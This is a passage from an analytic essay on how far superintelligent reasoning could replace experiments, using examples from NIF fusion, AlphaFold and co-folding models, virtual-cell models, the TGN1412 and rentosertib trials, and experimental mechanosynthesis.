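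### Calibration and its limits

Calibration means adjusting a simulation until it agrees with measurements. In 2012 the Livermore team had to change the strength of the simulated X-rays by up to 60% to reproduce how the capsule moved. A better description of the capsule material cut the correction to about 20%, which suggests that the original correction had partly compensated for a different error.

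A calibrated simulation can be accurate near the measurements and wrong further away. Suppose a simulation leaves out a loss that grows with the square of the laser's power. At a power of 100 units it predicts a push of 100, but the measured push is 80, so a researcher multiplies every prediction by 0.8. The result now matches the measurement, which hides the missing loss, but the simulation still doesn't model it. At 110 units the corrected simulation predicts 88 and the true value is 85.8, an error of under 3%. At 200 units it predicts 160 and the true value is 120.

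NIF's designers faced this problem on a large scale. Lindl's *The National Ignition Campaign* (2009) cites the large body of data from two earlier lasers, Nova and Omega, as one argument for plastic capsules. NIF's energy of 1.8 megajoules was 15 times Nova's 120 kilojoules. Agreement with Nova's results was evidence for the simulation codes, but the campaign depended on how the codes performed in conditions Nova couldn't reach.

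### Certifying weapons without exploding them

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in September 1992. The directors of its weapons laboratories report every year on whether the weapons would work and whether a nuclear test is needed to be sure. They rely on inspections, experiments on parts, and computer codes calibrated on the old tests.

This is closer to interpolation than NIF's first campaign was, because most of the weapons are very similar to devices the laboratories exploded. But plutonium ages, and factories replace old parts with new ones that may differ slightly. To check such changes, Livermore exposed samples from an old plutonium core and a newly made one to the neutrons from a NIF shot in October 2025. Such an experiment can show whether the two materials respond the same way, but not how a whole weapon would perform.

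Nobody can check the certifications against results, as they can NIF's forecasts, because there have been no full explosions to compare them with. The 2012 failure is a much stronger reason to distrust similar codes on a radically new weapon than on an old one. Either way, the stockpile does not support the strong claim, because the codes depend on about a thousand past explosions.

### Whether better reasoning could have reached ignition sooner

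A better reasoner could probably have saved several years. The 2013 experiments that raised yields tenfold used the same laser and plastic capsules as before, and changed mainly the shape of the laser pulse. The theory of how ripples grow already implied that a stronger start to the pulse would make the shell more stable but reduce compression. Someone who took the uncertainty in the codes seriously might have tried the safer pulse first, and might also have considered the effect of the tent holding the capsule.

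People in the field mostly describe problems they underestimated. Hurricane (2023) says in another talk that stability, symmetry and high compression all proved harder than the team expected, and that results were more sensitive to target and laser quality. He adds that every breakthrough came from designs with modest compression, while the more ambitious ones still fall short of their predictions. In AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), John Lindl credits better models, but also better instruments, better capsules and a more powerful laser.

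Much of that list required building things. When NIF opened, it lacked most of the instruments for ignition experiments, and installing and testing them took about half of the first campaign. Manufacturers had to learn to make large diamond capsules with few flaws, and engineers had to protect the laser's optics before it could deliver 2.05 megajoules. Several of the 2012 reviewers, who had three years of results, were optimistic about ignition within a few years, but it took ten. With only the data from 2009, a superintelligence might have chosen a much better first design, but it would have had no measurements of how the new capsules varied. The later repeats showed that this variation could determine the outcome.

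Livermore now uses AI to speed up the design work. Its Multi-Agent Design Assistant ran thousands of simulations from a hand-drawn capsule and a written request, and produced a new target design. The laboratory plans to raise the laser's energy to 2.6 megajoules, and predicts that this will make yields above 30 megajoules possible. It has lowered the limit from 2.2 megajoules to 1.9 while it repairs damage from debris, so the designs are likely to be ready well before the laser that can test them.

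## Proteins and drugs: prediction that rests on past experiments

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but for decades they had to measure each shape in a laboratory, which often took months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted these shapes with a typical error of about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of an atom. Like the recalibrated fusion codes, it relied on earlier measurements.

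### Yudkowsky's argument and the reply to it

Yudkowsky sees AlphaFold 2 as a warning to sceptics. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he recalls critics asking how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and says "one hears less of this after the advent of AlphaFold 2". Protein folding mattered to him because he thought proteins could be a route to molecular machines. In 2008 he had argued only that a superintelligence could predict the structures of proteins chosen for their simple folding, but AlphaFold 2, a far weaker AI, later predicted the structures of most natural proteins.

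He later used the same argument against titotal's view that some predictions take too much computing. He said that anyone reasoning that way in 2008 would have pointed to the many weak forces and fragile intermediate states in a folding protein and concluded that AlphaFold 2 was impossible. This is a good argument against assuming that a problem is hopeless because its exact equations are too hard to solve, but it has much less bearing on whether a superintelligence could do without experiments.

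AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that people had measured. According to a news story reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, holds the known structures of about 160,000 proteins. *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?* (McDonough, 2024) traces this work back to the early 1950s, when John Kendrew and Max Perutz set out to model a protein in three dimensions. At a common estimate of about $100,000 per structure, the collection would cost about $16 billion to replace.

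Optimists can answer that all this information was available before anyone knew how to use it so well. That supports the moderate claim, since a better method extracted far more from old experiments and made many new ones unnecessary. Physicists have also had some success without the archive. In 2011 a purpose-built supercomputer simulated the motion of every atom in 12 small proteins, and the simulated proteins folded into roughly the right shapes. But the largest had only 80 amino acids, while a typical human protein has several hundred. The formulas for the forces between atoms also came partly from measurements.

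### How AlphaFold 2 uses structures and sequences

Besides the measured structures, AlphaFold 2 uses the amino acid sequences of related proteins in other species. Suppose a database holds 1,000 versions of one protein, and positions 12 and 87 each carry a positive charge in half of them and a negative charge in the other half. If the two positions were unrelated, their charges would match in about 500 versions. If the charges never match, the positions probably touch, because like charges would repel and destabilise the protein.

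The program works roughly like this:

1. It searches databases for related sequences, and for measured structures of similar proteins.
2. A neural network compares the sequences and estimates how close each pair of amino acids is.
3. The network turns these estimates into a position for every atom, then repeats the process several times to refine them.
4. It gives each part of the structure a confidence score from 0 to 100.

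During training, the developers adjusted the network to bring its predictions closer to the measured structures. Evolution had also supplied useful data, because organisms whose proteins didn't fold properly were less likely to leave descendants.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, attribute AlphaFold 2's success with proteins that resemble no measured structure to patterns in billions of sequences. AlphaFold 2 does worse on "orphan" proteins, which have few known relatives. So it can predict structures quite unlike those it learned from, as long as it has another source of evidence.

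Predicting a protein's shape is also easier than designing a protein for a job. Yudkowsky concedes that AlphaFold 2 didn't solve the design problem, because nobody can give it a chemical function and get back a protein that performs that function in a watery, crowded environment.

### Drug molecules unlike the training data

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. Chemists call such a molecule a ligand. Newer programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of the protein and its ligand together, a method called co-folding. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the ligand's atoms are, on average, within two ångströms of their measured positions.

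*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026) reports that, by that standard, AlphaFold 3 predicted 80.5% of a common test set correctly, and 93.2% when given the pocket's location. But Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of the complexes in that set closely resembled something in the training data. They built a larger test from 2,600 protein–ligand complexes published after the training cutoff. The accuracy of all four programs they tested fell steadily as the complexes became less similar to the training data.

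The unfamiliar complexes weren't physically harder. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave an older, physics-based program the correct shape of the protein, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. For familiar complexes, copying the ligand's position from the most similar known complex worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3. A newer program, Boltz-2, had trained on more than 25,000 additional structures. The added structures made more of the test complexes familiar, but Boltz-2 was no better on those that remained unfamiliar.

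Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested the programs' grasp of physics by sabotaging the pocket. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They replaced the 11 amino acids touching the ATP in three ways:

- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what held the ATP in place;
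- with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should fill the pocket;
- with amino acids of very different size and polarity from the originals.

All four programs kept the ATP in almost the same place after the first change. After the second, two of them still put it entirely inside the blocked pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues then ran physical simulations of the altered proteins. The ATP was bound 61% of the time in the natural pocket, 42% of the time in the glycine version and never in the other two. The glycine result is therefore weak evidence against the programs, but they did fail on the other two versions.

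Masters and colleagues found the same failure in other proteins when they repeated the three changes on 285 complexes using AlphaFold 3. In more than half of the cases that AlphaFold 3 had originally predicted correctly, it left the ligand in the same place after the changes had disrupted the binding pocket. Its confidence scores didn't reliably identify the mistakes.

The programs did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues blocked a sugar's binding points one by one, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket, and another program moved it at once. The researchers also offer a plausible explanation for the failures. Changing 11 amino acids leaves most of the protein unchanged, so the database search returns the same relatives and the network receives nearly the same evidence.

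More encouraging results came in October 2026. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, had measured how hundreds of possible antiviral drugs bind to Mac1, a part of the COVID-19 virus, and had not yet published the results. On 489 of these, the programs compared as follows:

| Program | Ligands placed correctly |
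|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | about 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 (physics-based) | 40% |

AlphaFold 3 did about as well on ligands chemically unlike those in its training data as on similar ones. This seems to conflict with Škrinjar and colleagues' results, but the two groups measured familiarity differently: Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared how ligands sit in protein pockets. A chemically new ligand can still sit in a familiar way, and up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the programs' training cutoff.

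Some ligands also change the shape of the protein. In 20 of the complexes, a loop beside the pocket swung open by about eight ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 failed to predict this in any of them. A chemist relying on its predictions would not have known about the extra space. For well-studied proteins, these programs can already save a lot of laboratory work by helping chemists choose which molecules to make next. They are much less dependable when a molecule binds in a new way, which chemists looking for a new type of drug often want.

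### Predicting how cells respond

A drug that binds as intended may still not do what its designers want inside a cell. Cells contain thousands of kinds of proteins that affect one another, and biologists haven't measured the rates of most of their reactions. Several groups are trying to build "virtual cells", programs that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. Many groups first train a network on measurements from millions of cells, hoping it will learn how genes work together.

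In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (*Nature Methods*, 2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven deep-learning models on data from an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in cancer cells. The models received the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the results for the other pairs.

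The simplest serious competitor just added the two separate effects:

predicted activity = (activity after changing A) + (activity after changing B) − (normal activity)

If another gene's activity is normally 10 on a logarithmic scale, and changing A raises it to 12 while changing B raises it to 11, this formula predicts 13 for changing both. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the formula.

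Addition is hard to beat because genes usually don't interact much. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found only 5,035 clear interactions among 124,000 possible ones, about 4%. But a virtual cell would be most useful for predicting those interactions, and the models were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicted no change.

The models also failed to consistently beat simple methods at predicting the effects of changing genes that had not been changed in their training data. A simple linear model trained on similar experiments in a different cell type beat all the other methods. Pretraining on millions of undisturbed cells helped only slightly. This fits Duraisamy's point that learning which things occur together isn't enough. The study used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, but *Systema* (2025) also found that simple averages performed about as well as leading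 models on ten datasets.

Researchers have made some progress since then. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports that a model trained on many different intervention experiments outperformed earlier deep-learning models at predicting new ones. But *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical correction matched or beat several deep models on four datasets. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), a review, notes that large pretrained models look better on some newer measures of accuracy and considers the question open.

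This evidence suggests that more of the kind of data biologists already have in abundance won't be enough to predict how cells behave, and that some of the missing information has to come from disturbing cells and measuring the result. It doesn't show that cells are too complicated for a superintelligence to predict.

### The TGN1412 trial

Animal tests are meant to catch dangers that cell experiments miss, but they can miss dangers too. On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Their dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, was 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within 90 minutes they had headaches, nausea, fever and falling blood pressure, and soon their organs began to fail. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts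 of his fingers.

T cells, a type of immune cell, normally need two signals before they attack. One comes from recognising a foreign substance, and the other through CD28, a protein on their surface. TGN1412 bound to CD28 in a way that activated T cells without the first signal. In rats, this had mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system. In the volunteers, it activated effector memory T cells, which react quickly to infections the body has met before. These cells released large amounts of inflammatory substances, a reaction known as a cytokine storm.

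British government scientists later found that the monkeys had been unharmed because their effector memory T cells don't carry CD28, so the drug couldn't activate them. Monkeys had seemed a good test because the part of CD28 that TGN1412 binds is the same in monkeys and humans. An earlier test on human blood cells had also missed the danger because the antibody was dissolved in liquid. When the scientists fixed it to a plastic surface, the cells reacted strongly.

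Someone who had read widely enough might have suspected a problem, because immunologists had reported in 2002 that effector memory T cells in rhesus macaques, a closely related monkey, lack CD28. But that reader would have had to recognise that this difference mattered, among the many others between monkeys and people, and to predict how strongly the human cells would respond.

A short calculation would have given a more practical warning. For a 70-kilogram man the dose was 7 milligrams. Spread through 2.5 litres of blood plasma, that gives a concentration of about 19 nanomolar, a unit that counts molecules per litre. The fraction of CD28 molecules that the antibody occupies is roughly

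C / (C + K)

where C is the concentration and K, about 1.9 nanomolar for TGN1412, is the concentration at which half are occupied. The result is about 91%. Although the dose was tiny compared with the monkeys', it was enough to bind nearly all of its target. Occupying only 10% would have taken about 1/90 of the dose.

The calculation could not have predicted a cytokine storm, but it gave a good reason to start lower. The investigators also dosed the men about ten minutes apart. If they had waited a day after dosing the first man, they would probably have harmed one man instead of six. Like the yield margin at Castle Bravo, a lower dose and a longer wait would have worked without anyone knowing what the danger was. A later trial of the same antibody began at 1/1,000 of the 2006 dose, and the volunteers tolerated it.

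### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and often kills within three to five years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company took about 18 months and made fewer than 80 candidate molecules, whereas a conventional project often takes several years and makes many hundreds.

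The first people took rentosertib in late 2021. A trial of 71 patients in China reported results in November 2024. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air in one breath than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That is promising, but the two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and individual results varied by roughly 180 millilitres. By the 16σ²/δ² rule of thumb used earlier for noisy experiments, reliably detecting the 118-millilitre difference between the groups takes about 37 patients in each.

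Insilico Medicine announced a larger, Phase 3 trial in July (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026) and reported in September that the first patient had received a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Phase 3 is normally the last stage before a company applies for approval. According to the Chinese financial news report *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (金融界, 2026), the trial will involve 320 patients at 47 hospitals for 52 weeks each. It will measure how quickly their lung capacity declines.

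If the trial succeeds and approval comes three to four years after its start, the drug would have taken ten or eleven years from the search for a target to approval. The AI-assisted design would account for about a seventh of that time. If a superintelligence had designed the same molecule in an afternoon, the remaining steps would still have taken about nine years. A superintelligence might save more time by designing a better drug, since many drugs fail in trials and companies then have to start again.

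### How much of the time is biology

Each patient takes the drug for 12 weeks in one of the two main trials and 52 weeks in the other. Those 64 weeks are about a seventh of the time between the first human dose and approval on that assumed schedule. The rest is spent finding patients, making the drug, raising money, analysing results and waiting for regulators. For example, 22 months passed between the results of the 71-patient trial and the first dose in Phase 3. A superintelligence could probably help with much of this, if people and institutions let it.

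The 52 weeks are harder to shorten, although biology alone doesn't fix them. Suppose patients normally lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year and a drug halves the loss. After a year, the drug has saved 100 millilitres. If individual results vary by 300 millilitres, the rule of thumb gives 144 patients per group. After 12 weeks, the drug has saved only 23 millilitres, and with the 180-millilitre variation of the earlier trial, detecting that would take nearly 1,000 patients per group. Investigators can therefore shorten the trial by enrolling more patients, but these are hard to find because the disease is rare.

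Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow in large part because they have to measure drugs that barely work, and that a more effective drug can be tested on fewer patients. He cites the COVID-19 vaccines as an example of how fast trials can go. Volunteers first received the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in April 2020, and Britain authorised it that December. Governments had paid for manufacturing in advance, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. The virus's rapid spread also helped, because 170 cases of illness appeared among the volunteers within months, all but eight of them in the placebo group.

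Better drugs don't make rare side effects easier to find. If half of the 320 patients in the new trial take rentosertib, a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 15% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰). To have a 95% chance of seeing it, investigators would have to give the drug to about 3,000 people. A side effect that takes five years to develop would not appear in a 52-week trial, no matter how many people took part.

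## Molecular nanotechnology: designs analysed before anything is built

Unlike Insilico Medicine, which could make and test its drug molecules soon after designing them, the American engineer Eric Drexler could not make or test the machines in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, because nobody knew how to build them. He proposed making objects by mechanosynthesis, which means moving reactive molecules to exact positions where they bond to a growing structure. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about and react wherever they happen to meet.

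One machine of the kind Drexler explored is a gear assembly of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in haemoglobin. His long-term goal was a desktop factory. In letters that Baum (2003) presents in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, he describes tiny devices that join molecules into parts, and larger ones that join the parts into products, including more factories. He expected these factories to be very fast, because an arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, can move back and forth a million times as often.

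### Exploratory engineering

Drexler's method, exploratory engineering, uses known physics and generous safety margins to show that a device is possible, without explaining how to make it. For example, *Nanosystems* describes computers made of sliding diamond rods. In 1992 these were easier to analyse than electronic computers of that size, though Drexler didn't think they were the best possible computers.

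Robert Freitas, who writes about medical uses of nanotechnology, applied the method in 1998 to an artificial red blood cell. He calculated that a diamond or corundum shell about a thousandth of a millimetre wide could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, and planned to fill it with gas at only 1,000. The shell would hold even if he had overestimated its strength tenfold. By his calculation, the artificial cells would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural ones. Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe the design on the If Anyone Builds It website, accept that it might not work as drawn and that building it is "another matter entirely".

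The method has had some impressive successes. Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation about rockets used this equation:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket needs a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth, ignoring air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the climb. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to start with about 12 times its final mass. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is about 1 kilometre per second, the figure is about 73,000 times. The calculation rules out gunpowder for any engine design, but it doesn't show how to build an engine that won't melt or explode.

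In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites above the equator could relay radio and television to almost the entire world. At a height of about 36,000 kilometres, a satellite circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot. Epoch AI estimates that he was about 19 years ahead of the technology. He was right about the orbit, but he imagined the satellites as crewed space stations.

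In a 1959 lecture on miniaturisation, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that at 100 atoms per bit, every book ever written would fit in a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a good prediction, and note that a modern memory card holds 1/57 as much in a storage element 0.6 millimetres wide. That element stores about 6,000 times less data per unit volume than Feynman's cube would. His calculation correctly showed that storage could become much denser, but it could not show how much denser engineers would make it by any given date.

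Epoch AI admits that it selected its successes to make a point. The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) gives a more balanced set of comparisons, because it compares Drexler's work not only with Tsiolkovsky's but also with studies of space elevators, cables from the ground into orbit that nobody has built.

### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic of mechanosynthesis was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he argued that a machine assembling things atom by atom would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release the atoms.

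Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to bring the whole molecule to the right place. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the molecular machines that cells use to make proteins.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and how they would work outside water. He pointed out that biology can't make steel or silicon crystals, and that nobody knew of an equally precise chemistry that worked in a vacuum. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together instead of letting them drift and collide, which would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the molecules or their positions, or choose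 something else to build.

Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually cause a reaction, but rarely the intended one. He thought the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

Neither man could point to many experiments, which also made the dispute hard for the National Research Council committee to judge. The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but said that a calculation showing that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such factories might become, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

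### What laboratories had built by 2026

The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies has done much of the recent experimental work on mechanosynthesis. Its researchers include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who has worked with Drexler. They use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the tiny current between them. Researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so they can't precisely control how the tip will react.

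Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the two sides:

1. They scatter tall molecules over a silicon surface and bring a flat silicon chip close to them. Each upright molecule acts as a tip and produces an image of the chip.
2. They choose a molecule and use a voltage to remove the iodine atom that caps it. This exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
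3. They switch the voltage off and move the chip towards the molecule, going slightly closer on each try, until the two react.
4. They pull the chip away and use a fresh molecule to take an image of the result.

The molecule may leave its carbon pair on the chip or pull an atom off it, depending on which bond breaks as the chip moves away. Barrera and colleagues used the method to remove single hydrogen atoms.

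In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported building with carbon. They covered the chip with hydrogen, removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site, and placed a carbon pair there. They then put a second pair beside it and extended both into four-carbon chains. A month later, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, reported experiments on bare silicon. These are the main success rates:

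| Task | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
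| Leave a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned molecule | 163 of 163 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

The four carbon-building steps by Cowie and colleagues have a combined success rate of about 70% (0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84) and produce a pattern of eight carbon atoms. The largest pattern in the same work contains 18, arranged in an X. Most of these experiments were done at 4 kelvin in an extremely good vacuum, though 100 of the 163 silicon removals were at 77 kelvin. The company hopes to sell products based on the technique and doesn't publish its underlying data.

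These results refute Smalley's claim that precise chemistry needs an enzyme-like helper and a liquid. His doubts about the number of reliable reactions have held up better, since the list is still short. It includes removing hydrogen or silicon atoms and adding carbon pairs, but these reactions don't come close to covering the range of materials a factory would need.

The error rates are also far from what Drexler's machines would require. Even 163 successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. An even chance of building a 3,500-atom gear one atom at a time without a mistake would require a failure rate of about one in 5,000 per atom. Larger building blocks would reduce the number of steps, and a factory could correct some mistakes. Blue and colleagues corrected one when they removed a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step.

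### The case that the task is mostly thinking

Yudkowsky and Soares write that developing molecular nanotechnology "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they don't expect the testing phase to be very long.

The argument starts from the molecular machines that already exist in nature. A single-celled alga is a solar-powered factory that can copy itself in less than a day. Its ribosomes can make any protein they have instructions for, and proteins can help make materials that aren't protein, such as wood and bone. A superintelligence might therefore order ordinary proteins, use them to make a simple tool, and use that tool to make stronger and more precise ones.

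Sceptics could ask why, if such tools are possible, evolution never produced them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that evolution keeps a change only if it helps at once, and an arm that positions molecules is useless until it is complete. An engineer can plan all the parts together. This is a good reply, but algae show only that protein machines can work in water. They are much weaker evidence that diamond machines can work in a vacuum.

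Optimists also point out that a designer needs only one design that works and can choose molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict, so it doesn't have to predict how every molecule behaves. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about proteins in 2008.

The silicon experiments support Drexler's argument to Smalley that engineers could change the molecule when a reaction went wrong. Blue and colleagues wanted a molecule that would pull silicon atoms off the chip instead of leaving its carbon pair behind. They replaced the germanium atom that held the pair with a carbon atom, which they calculated would raise the energy needed to break that bond from 5.21 to 5.49 electronvolts. They also shortened the molecule's legs so that it could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in every trial. But they already knew from hundreds of earlier trials how the old molecule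 behaved.

### Why a first attempt would probably fail

The forum post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that even a superintelligence would need specialised laboratories and repeated prototypes. It accepts that an engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, but says this is because other people have already measured how every part behaves. No comparable catalogue of measured parts exists for molecular machines.

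In a passage from *Radical Abundance* that a commenter quotes under the post, Drexler acknowledges how much engineers rely on measurement. He writes that they look up the strength of a particular grade of steel in a table, or pull on a sample until it breaks, and that nobody calculates it. He adds that a few such measurements can support a huge range of designs. On that view, a superintelligence might need to test only a small set of building blocks, and could calculate how to combine them.

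Simulations could replace some of those tests, but exact quantum calculations require far too much computation for systems of this size, and approximate ones are least reliable when two outcomes have nearly equal energies. Cowie and colleagues calculated that breaking the bond between their molecule and its carbon pair takes 5.20 electronvolts, and breaking the new bond between the pair and the chip takes 5.14. Errors of around 0.1 electronvolts are common with this kind of calculation, so the difference was too small to show which bond would break. The calculated values slightly favoured breaking the bond to the chip, but in the experiments the pair usually stayed on the chip.

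The same molecule left its carbon pair on the prepared, hydrogen-covered chip in 93% of trials, but on bare silicon in only 54%. A safety margin like the one in Freitas's shell can make up for uncertainty about a material's strength, but it helps with a reaction only if the designer can find molecules that strongly favour one outcome.

In comments on a 2023 post by titotal, the head of another company working on molecular nanotechnology described a more serious failure. Freitas and Merkle had used simulations to design a set of tools for building diamond, but according to the commenter, some of the predicted reaction sequences turned out to be wrong in the laboratory. The commenter expects years of laboratory work whether a human or a machine does the designing, because chemists have no large collection of measured diamond-building reactions to check simulations against. The commenter doesn't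 say which reactions failed or by how much, so this is weak evidence on its own, but someone trying to make the technology work has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

A complete system would also have to pass through several stages. In 2003 Drexler suggested starting with molecules that assemble themselves into simple machines in a liquid, using those machines to gain limited control over where molecules react, and then building better machines with that control. Suppose there are five stages, and a superintelligence has to design all of them before testing any. If each has a 90% chance of working and the chances are independent, the whole plan works with a probability of

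0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59%.

If each stage has only a 50% chance, the result is

0.5⁵ = 0.03, or about 3%.

The stages probably aren't independent. If all five designs rely on the same simulation method, an error in the method could ruin several of them, while a sound method would help them all. If the stages always succeed or fail together, the plan's chance of success is 90% instead of 59%, or 50% instead of 3%. But an earlier stage can make a later one harder. When Cowie and colleagues extended the second carbon pair, next to a finished chain, they repeatedly got an unwanted structure that they had not seen in the earlier steps. They suspect that the new carbon sometimes bonded to the neighbouring chain.

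Shared errors also limit the benefit of trying many plans at once. If ten plans each have a 3% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%, but it falls to zero if all ten are based on the same mistake.

Testing each stage before starting the next would help much more. If each attempt at a stage had a 50% chance of success, and each failure were followed by a new, independent design, a stage would take two attempts on average and all five would take ten. Without tests between stages, the superintelligence would need an average of 32 attempts at the entire plan. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore be right that the testing phase would be short, even though one-shot success is unlikely.

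Yudkowsky answered the forum post with the AlphaFold 2 comparison he has used against other sceptics. But the post's main objection is that molecular machines have no archive of measurements like the one AlphaFold 2 was trained on.

### A cautious assumption that misled a later calculation

A footnote on the If Anyone Builds It website describes how an error in *Nanosystems* affected later work. Drexler assumed that a single hit from a radiation particle would disable a molecular machine. The assumption was false but a reasonable precaution for his purpose, because a design that works even when every hit disables a machine should also work when most hits do little damage.

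Freitas later used the assumption to estimate how fast self-copying machines could multiply. In his calculation, most of each machine's mass was shielding he thought it would need, and making that shielding slowed the copying. The result was not the upper limit he took it for, because machines without the shielding could multiply faster.

An assumption that is cautious for judging whether a machine can work may lead to a large underestimate of how fast it could spread. Suppose an unshielded machine copies itself in one hour, and shielding triples its mass and copying time. In a day, one shielded machine becomes 256 (2⁸), while one unshielded machine becomes almost 17 million (2²⁴).

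The mistake lasted for years partly because nobody had a machine to expose to radiation. A careful reader could have noticed that Freitas was using the assumption for a different purpose, so a superintelligence might have caught the error without any experiment. Finding out how much damage a real machine could survive would have been harder.

### Epoch AI's proposal

In July 2026 Epoch AI suggested a way to make such disagreements more precise. It proposed that some researchers should:

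1. Choose a technology and define it exactly.
2. State their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long those workers would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use.

Epoch AI could name only one public example of this kind of engineering analysis that makes explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that it could double in size within weeks.

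The estimate can assume a billion AI workers as good as the best human experts, rather than a superintelligence. If they could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter workers could too. If they couldn't, the estimate would show which step limited them, and people could then argue about whether greater intelligence would help with that step.

For mechanosynthesis, the answer would depend heavily on how long each test takes. Suppose AI workers can design any of the five stages instantly, each design has a 50% chance of working, and building and testing one takes three months. Testing one design at a time, they would need about ten tests, or two and a half years. If they tested ten independent designs for a stage at once, at least one would almost always work, and the five stages would take about 15 months. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten either schedule unless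 it also led to better designs or quicker tests.

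## Spacecraft: first-use success and how far thinking can save tests

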